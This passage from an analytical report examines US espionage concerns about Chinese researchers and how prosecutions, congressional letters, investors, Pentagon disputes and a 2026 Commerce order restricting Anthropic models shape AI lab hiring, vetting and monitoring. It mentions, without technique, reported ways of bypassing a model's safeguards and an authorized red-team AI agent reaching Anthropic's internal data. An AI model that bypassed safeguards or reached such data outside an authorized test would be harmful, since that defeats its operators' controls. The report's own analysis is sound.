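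The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was greater in fields that relied more on NIH money and Chinese collaboration. It was also greater for Asian scientists with Chinese partners than for their colleagues. These patterns make it likely that the scrutiny caused at least part of the decline. In interviews, 12 scientists described lost funding, trouble finding Chinese students and collaborators, and reluctance to start new projects with China.

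The NIH investigations overlapped with the Justice Department's initiative but were separate from it, and the study cannot isolate the effects of the prosecutions. A later NIH director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had unintentionally created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*.

*Building a Wall Around Science*, by Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), covers an earlier stage of scientific careers. They collected the online CVs of 129,223 people who started doctorates between 2008 and 2019 and used names to infer who was ethnically Chinese. From 2016 onwards, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely, relative to other students, to choose an American university, a fall of about 15 percent from the average rate. Among students from the top tenth of universities, the fall was 5.7 percentage points.

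Graduates already in the United States changed their behaviour less. Ethnically Chinese graduates became 3.6 percentage points, or about 4 percent, less likely to take their first job there. Flynn and colleagues also found that the output of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8 to 11 percent relative to similar colleagues. The results on students may not hold for everyone, because people choose whether to post a CV on the site and those who do tend to publish more.

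### Separating the initiative from other causes

The pandemic cannot explain what Flynn and colleagues found, because their data end in 2019. But it could have affected the count of departures, since China's border controls, closed laboratories and family emergencies changed people's plans in 2020 and 2021.

The initiative cannot explain the start of the decline either, because it began two years later. Flynn and colleagues attribute the decline to political rhetoric, policy and public hostility that built up from 2016. Timing is a problem for that explanation too, because most students who began a doctorate in autumn 2016 had applied the previous winter, before Donald Trump won the Republican nomination.

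Visa rules probably mattered less at first. The State Department shortened some visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields in 2018, but earlier research cited by Flynn and colleagues found that student visa refusals did not rise. In 2020 a presidential proclamation barred many graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that supported China's military, which may have affected later departures.

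Better opportunities in China don't seem to explain the students' choices, because they became no more likely to study there and more of them went to other English-speaking countries. China probably appealed more to established scientists, because its universities offered them generous funding, prestige and capable assistants.

There is better evidence for a general sense of hostility. Enrolment fell more in Republican-leaning states, and the changes also affected ethnically Chinese researchers from third countries and people who were probably Chinese Americans, few of whom had reason to expect a visit from the FBI. *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (2026) likewise argues that the barriers went well beyond the initiative, and reports penalties for Chinese men but bonuses for Chinese women.

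The initiative probably worsened a decline that had already begun, but none of these studies shows how much of the decline it caused. For an AI lab, the exact amount matters less than the finding that people responded to the climate as well as to the rules. A company can treat its staff fairly and still lose applicants who have heard officials describe Chinese researchers as a threat.

### Did prosecutors treat Chinese defendants differently?

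*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) examined 276 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1996 and 2020. The research was a joint project with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. Court files rarely record ethnicity, so Kim inferred it from names.

| | Western names | All Asian names | Chinese names |
|---|---|---|---|
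| No conviction, or only for false statements or a similar offence | 11% | 26% | 25% |
| Summons to court instead of an arrest | 62% | 31% | 22% |
| Bail denied | 1.6% | 7.5% | 8.2% |
| Prison after conviction | 51% | 75% | 80% |
| Average sentence | 12 months | 23 months | 27 months |
| Press release about the charges | 51% | 80% | 83% |

Kim calls the people in the first row possibly innocent or falsely accused. Some may be guilty, because prosecutors also drop cases for other reasons, such as losing a crucial piece of evidence. The sentencing gap is hard to interpret because Kim could not compare the value of what people stole. The bail figures are also fragile because, with 137 Western-named defendants in the study, 1.6 percent is only about two people.

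The study also provides little evidence about the initiative itself. Most of the charges date from before 2018, and the sample excludes the cases against Anming Hu, Gang Chen and Franklin Tao because prosecutors used other laws. It does suggest that the initiative continued an older problem. In his earlier study, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018), Kim suggested that prosecutors may bring charges too soon when ambiguous evidence fits their image of a Chinese spy. He also acknowledged that his data could not rule out an increase in economic espionage by Chinese Americans.

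In *Red Scare?*, Fang and Li (2021) tried to tell these explanations apart. They assembled 253 cases with 419 defendants, some of them companies. In the finished cases, 30 of 99 defendants with Chinese names (30.3 percent) were acquitted or had their charges dismissed, compared with 39 of 215 others (18.1 percent).

Their test, called an outcome test, assumes that a prosecutor gains 1 from a conviction and loses *t* by bringing a case, so the prosecutor breaks even when the chance of conviction equals *t*. Potential thieves also respond to the risk of prosecution, and in the model each group's conviction rate settles at the *t* that prosecutors apply to it. The rates were about 0.70 for Chinese-named defendants and 0.82 for the others. Under the model, this means prosecutors accepted weaker cases against Chinese-named defendants, and that conclusion would hold even if Chinese people committed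 more thefts.

The conclusion depends on the model. Suppose prosecutors charge anyone with at least a 60 percent chance of conviction. If most cases against one group have a 90 percent chance and most against another have 65 percent, prosecutors will lose a larger share of cases against the second group even though they apply the same standard to both. Cases linked to China may well be harder to prove, because witnesses and records are often in China. Fang and Li looked separately at cases that were arguably close calls and found similar results, which makes prejudice more plausible but doesn't prove it.

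Two studies cast doubt on the claim by some defenders of the prosecutions that nationality matters, not ethnicity. Kim found that 31 percent of the Chinese defendants he counted as American citizens were never convicted or were convicted only of a minor offence such as a false statement. The share was slightly lower for Chinese defendants as a whole. Kim presumed people were citizens unless prosecutors said otherwise, so he probably counted some foreigners as Americans. Fang and Li checked citizenship in court documents and found that prosecutors charged Chinese Americans with more counts of trade-secret theft than they did other American citizens.

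Lewis (2021) points out in *What We Know—and Know We Don’t Know—About Economic Espionage and Being ‘Chinese’* that charged cases provide no information about thefts that investigators missed or prosecutors declined to pursue.

The finding on publicity bears most directly on outreach. Western-named defendants outnumbered Chinese-named ones by 137 to 104 in Kim's sample. If the press-release rates apply to everyone in it, the department publicised charges against about 86 Chinese-named defendants and 70 Western-named ones. A security chief who learned about trade-secret theft from press releases would therefore wrongly think that more Chinese-named than Western-named people were charged.

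### AI researchers since 2025

Established Chinese AI researchers have mostly stayed in the United States. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed up on 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions. That is high for a period that included most of the initiative and the pandemic, but there is no comparison group to show how many would have stayed without them.

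People who already have a job, a home and colleagues in a country are the least likely to leave it. Flynn and colleagues found a much larger change among students deciding where to go than among graduates deciding whether to stay. If AI follows the same pattern, labs would notice the loss several years after the students chose other countries, when there were too few strong applicants.

Chinese companies also depend less on returning researchers than they once did. In 2025, Stanford scholars examined the careers of the people who wrote papers for the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. This weakens the claim that China's progress in AI relies on people America drives away. A few returning researchers could still matter a great deal if they know how an American lab trains its best models.

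Refused job offers are harder to track than moves, because companies rarely publish them and candidates seldom explain their reasons in public. In September 2025 the White House announced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. A drop in applications after that date could reflect the fee as much as any fear of suspicion.

Foreign researchers considering an American job in 2026 also had to consider whether they would be allowed to work on the most advanced models. Administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees from those models, according to reporting that Just Security cites, but the idea was left out of a June executive order after companies objected. Such a proposal can deter people even if it never becomes a rule.

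### The case for targeted enforcement

These findings don't mean that the government should stop investigating Chinese espionage. At a House Select Committee hearing on 25 June 2026, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, argued that the danger was growing. In his *Statement for the Record* (2026), he called China's industrial espionage "one of the greatest threats facing the free world". He told the committee that companies, professors and academic researchers were "all fair targets" and asked for government and industry to work together more closely, according to IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets*.

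The convictions of Chinese intelligence officers and of people who stole secrets for Chinese companies support Shedd's argument. But the main AI example in IANS's report on the hearing was Alibaba's alleged attempt to copy Anthropic's models through distillation, which stricter hiring would not stop.

In testimony for the same hearing, John C. Yang, who leads the civil-rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC, accepted that Chinese espionage was a serious problem. *Testimony of John C. Yang* (2026) called for "precise, intelligence-driven enforcement" and argued that time spent on disclosure paperwork took away from pursuing real spies. It also described reports from University of Cincinnati faculty that FBI agents had visited their homes and workplaces and asked them to inform on Chinese colleagues. The faculty felt an implied threat of more scrutiny if they refused.

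Shedd and Yang both want investigators to pursue people who steal for the Chinese state. It is difficult to decide what should trigger an investigation, because investigators who wait for suspicious conduct will miss some careful spies, but starting from people's backgrounds means investigating many more innocent people.

### What carries over to company hiring

An AI lab that guards its training methods has better reason to worry about theft than most of the university departments that the initiative investigated. Academics usually want others to read and reuse their results. Only 3 percent of the cases in Kim's study involved secrets from academic or government research institutions, and almost all the rest involved businesses. A lab's rule against copying its files is also easy for employees to understand.

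But a job applicant has none of a defendant's protections. Hu learned what the government accused him of, his lawyer questioned the FBI agent in public, and a judge acquitted him. An applicant whom a lab rejects because of a vague warning gets a rejection email, with no charge to answer and no hearing that could clear them. The hiring manager may not realise that the warning influenced the decision.

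These mistakes are also hard to study, because a lab never learns whether a rejected applicant would have stolen anything. Fang and Li could look for prejudice in prosecutions because every finished case had an outcome. Managers have a reason to be too cautious, since they may have to explain hiring a thief, while nobody will complain about an honest researcher they turned away unless that person becomes famous elsewhere.

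Competition, however, discourages labs from rejecting too many good researchers, because a lab that does so will fall behind its rivals. A rejection also does far less harm than an arrest, since the applicant can try another company. That option helps less when only a handful of companies train the most advanced models and they all hear similar warnings from the same agencies.

A lab could still look for signs of bias. If it holds Chinese applicants to a higher standard, those it hires should perform better on average than their colleagues. It could also ask reviewers to assess applications that differ only in the candidate's name and place of education. Small numbers would limit both tests, and a difference in performance could have other causes, but the tests would give the lab some information about errors it otherwise wouldn't see.

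Fear may be just as hard to detect among existing staff. A 2025 study by Sim and Hong, which Flynn and colleagues cite, found that tensions with China led highly skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies to work harder. Managers might mistake that extra effort for enthusiasm. Olsen's warning that mistrust could harm security applies to employers too, since they also rely on people to report suspicious approaches.

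## How does a spy warning become pressure on hiring?

In a briefing, FBI agents can describe the threat and ask for cooperation, but they give no orders, and the lab's managers may change nothing. Managers are less free to ignore the warning once someone with power over the lab takes the same threat seriously. Investors control its funding, Congress can question its executives in public, the Pentagon can cancel its contracts, and the Commerce Department can restrict who uses its models.

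These people want different things. Some press labs to check staff more closely but still employ most of them. Others want labs to restrict access, so that certain employees keep their jobs but cannot see the most sensitive work. The harshest response is not to hire certain people at all. A lab's choice among these would matter a great deal to an applicant from China.

### Liability and bad publicity

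A lab's own lawyers may worry before anyone outside applies pressure. If a lab ignored an FBI warning about recruiters and then lost its training code to one of them, the thief's lawyers could argue that the lab had not taken the reasonable measures that trade-secret law requires. Shareholders might also use the warning. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignored signs of serious trouble. Such suits rarely succeed, particularly over ordinary business risks, but directors can protect themselves fairly easily by recording how they responded to a warning.

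A new background-check policy leaves a record, since it has a date and a budget. Rejecting applicants for their nationality carries legal risks, so a careful lawyer would probably recommend checks rather than a ban.

Public companies frequently keep quiet about theft because disclosure hurts their market value, according to *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (Lyons, 2026). Tom Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies resist economic espionage. He argued that executives think about quarterly results, while stolen technology can take years to appear in a competitor's product. If he is right, fear of bad publicity gives executives a stronger reason to hide a theft than to prevent the next one.

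### Investors

Officials have briefed technology investors as well as executives since at least 2018, and some investors have passed the warnings on to the companies they back. In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that had backed Elon Musk's xAI, had encouraged some of its companies to tighten staff vetting after warnings that spies were targeting technology developers.

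A young company will find such advice hard to ignore, because venture investors often sit on its board and it may need them for its next round of funding. Sequoia reportedly advised vetting people, not turning them away. But a startup with 15 employees has no security department, and its founder may find it easier to pass over an applicant than to pay for checks in another country.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, which gave investors another reason to think about foreign staff. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Ban Forces AI Investors to Reckon With Political Risk* (2026) called the order an unprecedented intervention in a leading lab's affairs. An investor who expects more such orders could reasonably ask how much of a lab's work would stop if its foreign employees lost access. Nobody knows how many investors ask this, because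 these conversations are private.

### What two senators asked nine companies

In April 2026 two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley of Iowa and Jim Banks of Indiana, wrote to nine companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and two younger labs, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. They asked each company to explain how it guards against Chinese espionage, manages insider threats, secures information about its models and notifies the government of threats, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*.

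At least two of the nine questions were directly about staff. One was about how the company vets people and monitors those in roles with privileged access. The other, in the version sent to Amazon, began "How many PRC [People's Republic of China] nationals does Amazon employ?", according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*. The senators also asked how many of these employees had "direct or indirect privileged access to weights or weight-adjacent assets", and how that number had changed over time. They set a deadline of 20 May.

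The question about numbers puts more pressure on hiring than the question about vetting, which a company can answer by describing whatever it already does. Executives who expect to give the figure again will assume that senators worried about espionage want it to fall, and the easiest ways to lower it are to hire fewer Chinese nationals or move them off sensitive work.

The figure is also a poor measure of risk. It falls when a Chinese engineer becomes an American citizen, because China does not recognise dual nationality, but the engineer keeps the same relatives, contacts and access. The senators' term "weight-adjacent assets" is vague too. One company might include everyone who works on training code and another only those who can copy the weights, so comparing their answers would be unreliable.

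The senators could not enforce the letters on their own, since a committee needs a subpoena to compel an answer, and companies can reply in private. But the companies had good reason to answer carefully, because Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, which handles bills on immigration and trade secrets, and Banks sits on a committee that oversees export controls. The senators also asked what government help would be useful. In June, Banks urged the administration to consider how to protect model weights from theft, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026).

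### What witnesses wanted from companies

Grassley's committee held a hearing on Chinese theft of American technology on 22 April. Lyons made the most far-reaching demands. He wanted the government to require everyone who holds a federal contract or grant to undergo a counterintelligence review and background checks for foreign influence. He also wanted Congress to give technology companies federal authority to check employees for "foreign ownership, control, or influence", and to override state laws that hinder those checks.

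The government normally applies that phrase to companies, where officials can look at shareholders and loans. Its meaning is less clear when applied to a person. A second salary from a Chinese military programme would surely count, but a flat in Shanghai inherited from a parent might too.

Lyons also proposed that the government publicly designate particular talent programmes and front companies and make it a crime to knowingly take money from them. He said this would give companies the "hook" they need to dismiss employees who take part. The rule would apply to people of any nationality, and Lyons told senators to target "the party-state apparatus, not the Chinese people".

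Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was by then interim head of CSET. Her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) was mostly about distillation, but she also asked Congress to consider removing legal barriers to "intensive personnel vetting and monitoring". She argued that any serious effort against insiders would need these practices, but that state employment law may discourage them. She wanted "a scalpel", meaning a way to identify individuals who should not see highly sensitive secrets and to monitor those who do, and warned against "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures".

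Lyons and Toner both wanted to make vetting easier, but they disagreed about how many people it should cover. Lyons's mandatory checks would apply to a university group with a federal grant to study crop diseases. Toner would focus on people with access to a lab's most valuable secrets, which fits the threat better and would not affect most foreign researchers.

Before the hearing, the third witness, Mark Cohen, wrote in China IPR's *Upcoming Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026) that an excessive focus on theft had not made the United States more technologically competitive.

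Some senators had other priorities. Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked whether beating China would do any good if it displaced millions of American workers, according to IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026). Dick Durbin, the committee's senior Democrat, criticised the administration's attempts to cut science funding and fire scientists. He also questioned Toner about the president's decision to sell American AI chips to China, according to Capitol Releases' *Durbin Questions Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2026).

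Six days earlier, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, had spoken more bluntly about Chinese staff as a witness at a House hearing. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), he called the scale of the Chinese presence in American labs "remarkable". He cited MacroPolo's figure for researchers who took their first degree in China and added that the vast majority of them were "likely Chinese nationals". MacroPolo's figure is based on education, not citizenship.

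Mahmood then argued that China's intelligence law, which requires citizens to cooperate with the security services, leaves these researchers "little choice but to comply". Beijing can pressure people who have family in China or hope to return, though the legal duty doesn't show how many researchers abroad it has approached or how many gave in. Mahmood also told the committee that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted Linwei Ding's thefts from Google. But nothing at Ding's trial indicated that his colleagues in China worked for the government.

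### Government contracts

A lab that wants classified work has to accept the government's conditions. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency, DCSA, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects. Congress has also told the Pentagon to write cybersecurity and physical security standards for its AI contractors. According to Mahmood, the Pentagon had not published them by April 2026. Mahmood wanted the Pentagon to impose standards on every American AI lab, including those that don't sell to the military.

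Although Anthropic had clearance, a Pentagon official cited its workforce as a security risk during a legal dispute. The company had refused to let the military use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued six days later. In a court filing that month, the official pointed to the company's foreign employees, including people with ties to China.

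Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, answered in a sworn declaration that the company's personnel go through the government's clearance vetting. According to AIChief's *Pentagon & Anthropic Nearly Aligned, Court Filing Reveals*, he added that, to his knowledge, Anthropic was the only AI company whose cleared staff had built the models intended for classified systems. This is a strong answer for the people who built those models but a weaker one for the rest of the company, because the government normally gives clearances only to American citizens, so Anthropic's foreign nationals would not usually have been vetted this way.

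The argument about staff seems to have had little to do with the original decision. The official made that argument after the designation, and the Pentagon's four-page justification consisted mainly of complaints about contract terms and Anthropic's statements to the press. Judge Rita Lin quotes the justification in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), her 27 August ruling for Anthropic. She wrote that "trust" was the only factor unique to the company that the government still relied on. She also noted that the official who wrote the justification had emailed Anthropic's chief executive on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal.

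Anthropic lost a parallel case under a different supply-chain law. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October the company asked for a rehearing.

Other labs could see how expensive such a dispute might become. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with their worries, and the company feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. The dispute began over how the military could use AI, not hiring, but officials had shown that they might bring up a lab's lawful employment of foreigners after falling out with it over something else. An executive who hopes for government work could conclude that employing fewer Chinese researchers would give officials less to use against the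 lab.

### The order that locked out foreign staff

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to release its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person anywhere without a licence. The order covered "Anthropic's own non-citizen employees", as Fortune (2026) put it, because officials treated giving them access inside the United States as an export. Lutnick threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which relayed Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for every customer.

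Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He acted after Amazon raised concerns that people could bypass the models' safeguards. Officials said Anthropic had failed to take those concerns seriously, while the company called the episode a misunderstanding about a narrow flaw, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). Neither account involves a spy among Anthropic's staff, so the order that affected foreign employees most in 2026 doesn't appear to have come from a warning about insiders.

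Lutnick relaxed it in two steps.

| Date | What he decided | Effect on Anthropic's foreign staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Both models need a licence for every foreign person | They lose access to both |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 needs no licence for Anthropic's foreign staff, or for approved organisations and their foreign staff | They may use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5 |
| 30 June | Neither model needs a licence | They may use both |

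The ban on Anthropic's foreign staff lasted two weeks for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence rules if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The order was poorly targeted as a defence against Chinese spying. Permanent residents aren't foreign persons under export rules, so the order covered a British engineer on a work visa but not a Chinese citizen with a green card.

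Its legal basis was also doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown could find no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreign person regardless of country. Its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) states that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Officials had also said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Now that Lutnick has withdrawn the licence requirement, a court may never decide whether it was lawful, so labs cannot rule out another such requirement.

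Other companies also had to start thinking about nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they needed internal controls to check the nationality of people using their models.

### The idea of a wider ban

Officials had already considered barring foreign employees at American labs generally from working with the most advanced models. The administration left that proposal out of its 2 June executive order after companies objected, according to Just Security, citing The Information. When Lutnick acted against Anthropic ten days later, people at OpenAI and elsewhere feared a crackdown on foreign talent, according to The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that America's lead in AI depends on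 hiring the best people from anywhere.

The proposal is known only from journalists' accounts, so it is unclear whether officials ever had a draft, which models they meant, or whether it would have covered permanent residents. It would have restricted access, and labs could still have hired whomever they liked. But people who train or test a lab's newest model have to use it, so a permanent ban on access would have amounted to a ban on employment in those jobs.

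### How directly each kind of pressure binds

| Source of pressure, most binding first | What happens to a lab that resists | What it has pressed labs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control order | Criminal or civil penalties | Cut foreign staff off from two models |
| Government contract | It loses the contract or its clearance | Vet the people who do classified work |
| Investors | The board may overrule managers, or funding may stop | Vet staff |
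| Congress | Bad publicity, and perhaps a subpoena or a new law | Explain their vetting and count Chinese nationals |
| Fear of lawsuits and headlines | Nothing, unless a theft comes to light | Keep a record of having acted |

Investors rank above senators as a source of pressure because an investor with a board seat can vote on a company's security policy, while two senators would need a subpoena to get an answer. The ranking would differ for Google or Microsoft, which don't depend on venture capital but have a lot to lose from a hostile Congress.

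None of these steps in 2026 included an instruction to stop hiring foreigners. The pressure comes from managers guessing what the government will do next. The June order kept foreign staff from a model for at most 18 days, or about 5 percent of a year. Even a manager who expected one such order every year would have little reason to prefer a clearly weaker American candidate. But a manager who saw a one in ten chance of a permanent ban soon after a foreign employee started would expect to lose about 10 percent of all the work that person would have done, plus the cost of finding a replacement. That manager would have a reason to choose an American over a foreign applicant of similar ability, even while trusting both completely.

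The government could reduce this fear without giving up its controls. Just Security recommends that it publish a clear framework for foreign employees' access, and Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department publish the technical thresholds at which a model becomes a concern. A lab could then tell foreign applicants, before hiring them, whether the job would need a licence.

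## What have AI companies changed in hiring and access?

In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI were screening employees and job applicants more closely. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, the newspaper's sources worked directly with the companies, which feared that foreign governments would use compromised workers to reach their data.

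By then, employers could buy such screening from outside companies. According to Saxena's summary of the same article, Strider Technologies sold a system that gathers information about foreign recruitment methods, such as Chinese talent programmes, and flags people for further checks. One security analyst told the newspaper that "simply maintaining ties to certain countries" could leave someone open to exploitation. An employer who applied that idea literally would flag much of the staff at any AI lab.

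Security was still casual at some labs. That same month, according to The Washington Times (2024), Gladstone AI, a firm that had investigated the labs in coordination with the State Department, described researchers taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. One insider told the firm that a lab security official wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's own had appeared. Gladstone did not name the labs, and it heard about the official's view second-hand.

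Labs have done much more since then. There is now public evidence that some screen applicants, restrict what employees can see and monitor employees at work. No leading lab is publicly known to refuse foreign researchers, though some OpenAI employees worry that the government will push labs to do so.

### OpenAI

In August 2025 OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. It has also recruited from the CIA, according to a Financial Times investigation relayed in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board.

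In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience, at a salary of $140,000 to $275,000. By late 2026 it was advertising for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, at $230,400 to $500,000 plus equity, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The investigator would search logs and access records, interview the people involved and work with law enforcement when necessary.

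A clearance would let the investigator hear classified warnings, but it also closes the job to nearly all foreigners. So at least one OpenAI job has a nationality barrier in practice, though it is not a research job. Not all the new security jobs are about spies. OpenAI has also advertised for a *Protective Intelligence & Threat Analyst* to assess physical threats to staff and offices.

OpenAI has also divided its offices. Constantin describes turnstiles, "tented spaces" and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms, each with its own access rules. These barriers would make it harder for an employee to walk into the wrong meeting, but they do little to protect files.

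The older complaint was about access to files. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone who could see the code could also see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights. OpenAI and one of the five also said the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

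In August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. That figure comes from a single source. If it is right, the move probably did more to protect OpenAI's secrets than any change in hiring, and it affected engineers of every nationality.

Monitoring has already led to a dispute unrelated to foreign governments. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers after an inquiry into leaks. Its security team had looked through their personal phones and found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher, according to press reports relayed by 虎嗅网. The three deny leaking anything. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Investigators hired to find spies can evidently also be used to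 find leakers, so these changes also matter to American researchers who talk to outsiders.

### Anthropic

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. It has hired people from American intelligence agencies to watch its own staff in "internal risk" roles. In 2025 it set up a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

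Anthropic gives more detail in two job advertisements. One is for an internal-risk investigator, who responds to technical alerts, runs cases from start to finish and conducts sensitive interviews with employees. The investigator works with software that collects security logs, detects sensitive data leaving the company and flags people who suddenly behave unusually. Anthropic expects the investigator to use its model, Claude, to speed up the work. The other advertisement is for a threat intelligence engineer, which pays $320,000 to $405,000. The engineer tracks state-backed hackers and exchanges information with other companies and the government.

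In the papers for its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had been, and expected to remain, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It added that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join, as Constantin reports. The statement about false identities concerns something that has already happened, unlike the hypothetical dangers that companies list in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic could face legal trouble if the statement were untrue.

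The quoted passage is the closest thing to public evidence of planted applicants at an AI lab, but it gives no number and does not link the applicants to an intelligence service. North Korean workers have taken remote jobs at many American companies under false names, often just to earn money for their government. A lab can defend itself against such applicants by verifying their identities, which requires no judgement about their nationality.

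Anthropic also tells applicants in its privacy policy that it may be unable to employ people who withhold certain personal information. That is weak evidence of security vetting, since any employer needs some personal details to hire someone.

### Meta, Google and xAI

Meta has put its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Access depends on a person's team rather than nationality, so a Chinese researcher in the lab can enter without the approval that an American executive from another department would need.

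Most of Google's record predates the report of tighter screening. In 2023 its AI division, Google DeepMind, told House lawmakers that it was rethinking how it published and shared research because of how China might use it, according to The Washington Times. This limited what outsiders could learn but did not restrict employees' access. Google had the strongest reason of any AI company to scrutinize its own staff after the FBI arrested its engineer Linwei Ding in March 2024, three months before the screening report.

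There is less to go on for xAI. Its investor Sequoia's advice on vetting does not establish that xAI received it or followed it.

### What is documented and what is feared

| Change | Public evidence | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before hiring | Anthropic's own statement; press reports about Google and OpenAI | What the checks cover, and whether foreigners face extra ones |
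| Limits on access | Statements by OpenAI and Anthropic; press reports about Meta | How many researchers lost access to something they needed |
| Monitoring at work | Job advertisements from OpenAI and Anthropic | Whom the investigators look at most often |
| Refusal to hire foreign researchers | None as a company policy; OpenAI employees fear pressure for it | Whether individual managers do it quietly |

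Some of the most intrusive measures are only proposals. The security chief of Verkada, a security camera maker, recommends that firms doing work related to national security examine applicants' finances and social media, use lie detectors if necessary and recheck employees' finances regularly. Nobody has shown that a leading lab does all of this. Executives may also not face the same scrutiny. A recruiter of security staff told reporters that security teams have no veto and that executives do what they like, which would leave a gap in the protection of a company's most valuable secrets.

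A lab can add investigators and still be insecure. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that used a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation. Level three is roughly the protection needed against criminal gangs and insiders, while levels four and five are for attacks by capable states. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts both labs at or just below level three. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below it.

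An outsider may not need an employee's help to get sensitive information. Cathedral, a security firm that took part in Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities, attacked the third-party software that Anthropic uses for personnel, customers and IT. In under 12 hours, its AI agent reached meeting notes, salaries, job offers, and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Stricter staff vetting would not have stopped the attack. Anthropic said the test affected only "limited" systems and did not reach weights or code.

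Employing foreign staff now carries a political risk as well as an alleged security risk. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the company warned investors in its *S-1*, the registration document it filed on 26 October 2026, that its public positions on AI could provoke "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Immigration officials approved H-1B visas for 219 people at Anthropic between the fiscal years 2021 and 2026. A judge has blocked the $100,000 fee on some H-1B visas, but the administration has proposed another fee of $103,265. A manager who hesitates to hire a foreign applicant in late 2026 may therefore be worried about visas rather than espionage.

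### The argument after the October arrest

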